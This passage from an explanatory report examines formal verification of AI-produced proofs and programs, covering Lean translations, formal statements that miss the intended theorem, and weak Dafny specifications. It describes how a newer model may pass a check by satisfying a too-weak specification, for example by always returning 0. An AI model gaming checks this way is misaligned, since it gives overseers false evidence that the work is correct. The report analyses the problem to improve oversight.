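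*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, November 2026) tested agents on a different task. Li and Wang translated 159 existing Rust programs into Lean and asked agents to prove the programs correct. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0%, compared with 3.8% for Opus 4.5 and 18.9% for the runner-up. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 89% of the smaller programs and half of the larger ones. However, the translation replaces the computer's rounded decimals with exact numbers and often ignores the size limits on whole numbers. Like many proofs about neural networks, these proofs don't cover rounding errors in the program that actually runs.

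### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but that version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

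That mistake would show up when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a model can prove it and the checker will accept the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of which include Lean code for their theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume the checker had confirmed the main result.

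There is a smaller mismatch in OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve a certain logic puzzle. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but one still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis. Anthropic also disproved the hypothesis, and had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper.

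Weak specifications are common in software. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the original program returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

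Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same input. Their tool proves weakness by altering the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different output. It proves strength by using Dafny to show that any two permitted outputs must be equal. Of 3,910 verified programs, 85% had weak specifications. Most of these were already labelled weak, but in one group, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

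Weakness in this sense isn't always a fault. If a route planner finds several equally short routes, its specification should allow any of them. A strong specification can also be wrong, since it might require exactly one output for each input and still use last year's tax rate. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful vericoding answers by hand and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

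A better model can make a weak specification more harmful. An older model might write a proper ladder program because its training data contains such programs, while a newer one may find that returning 0 is easier to prove. After the update, a pass from the same checker would be weaker evidence that the program does what was intended.

### Tasks that allow output checks

Output checks work best when people can state exactly what a good result is and a program can test for it. Examples include formal proofs, factorisations, timetables that must avoid clashes and programs with complete specifications. Such results may be extremely hard to find even though they are easy to check.

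When an AI system gives advice, a program can check parts of the output, such as whether a cited document exists, a sum is correct or a drug dose is below a stated limit. Advice can pass all these checks and still be bad for the person who receives it. Koomullil similarly distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated rule, which the Lean checks can do, from proving that a diagnosis is correct, which would require a formal description of the world. Koomullil doesn't intend the method for creative writing or open-ended generation.

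In research, the proof checker Lean can determine whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or which experiment a laboratory should run next. Developers still depend on people and grading models for those questions, and they have to measure the error rates of both again when the system starts producing a different kind of work.
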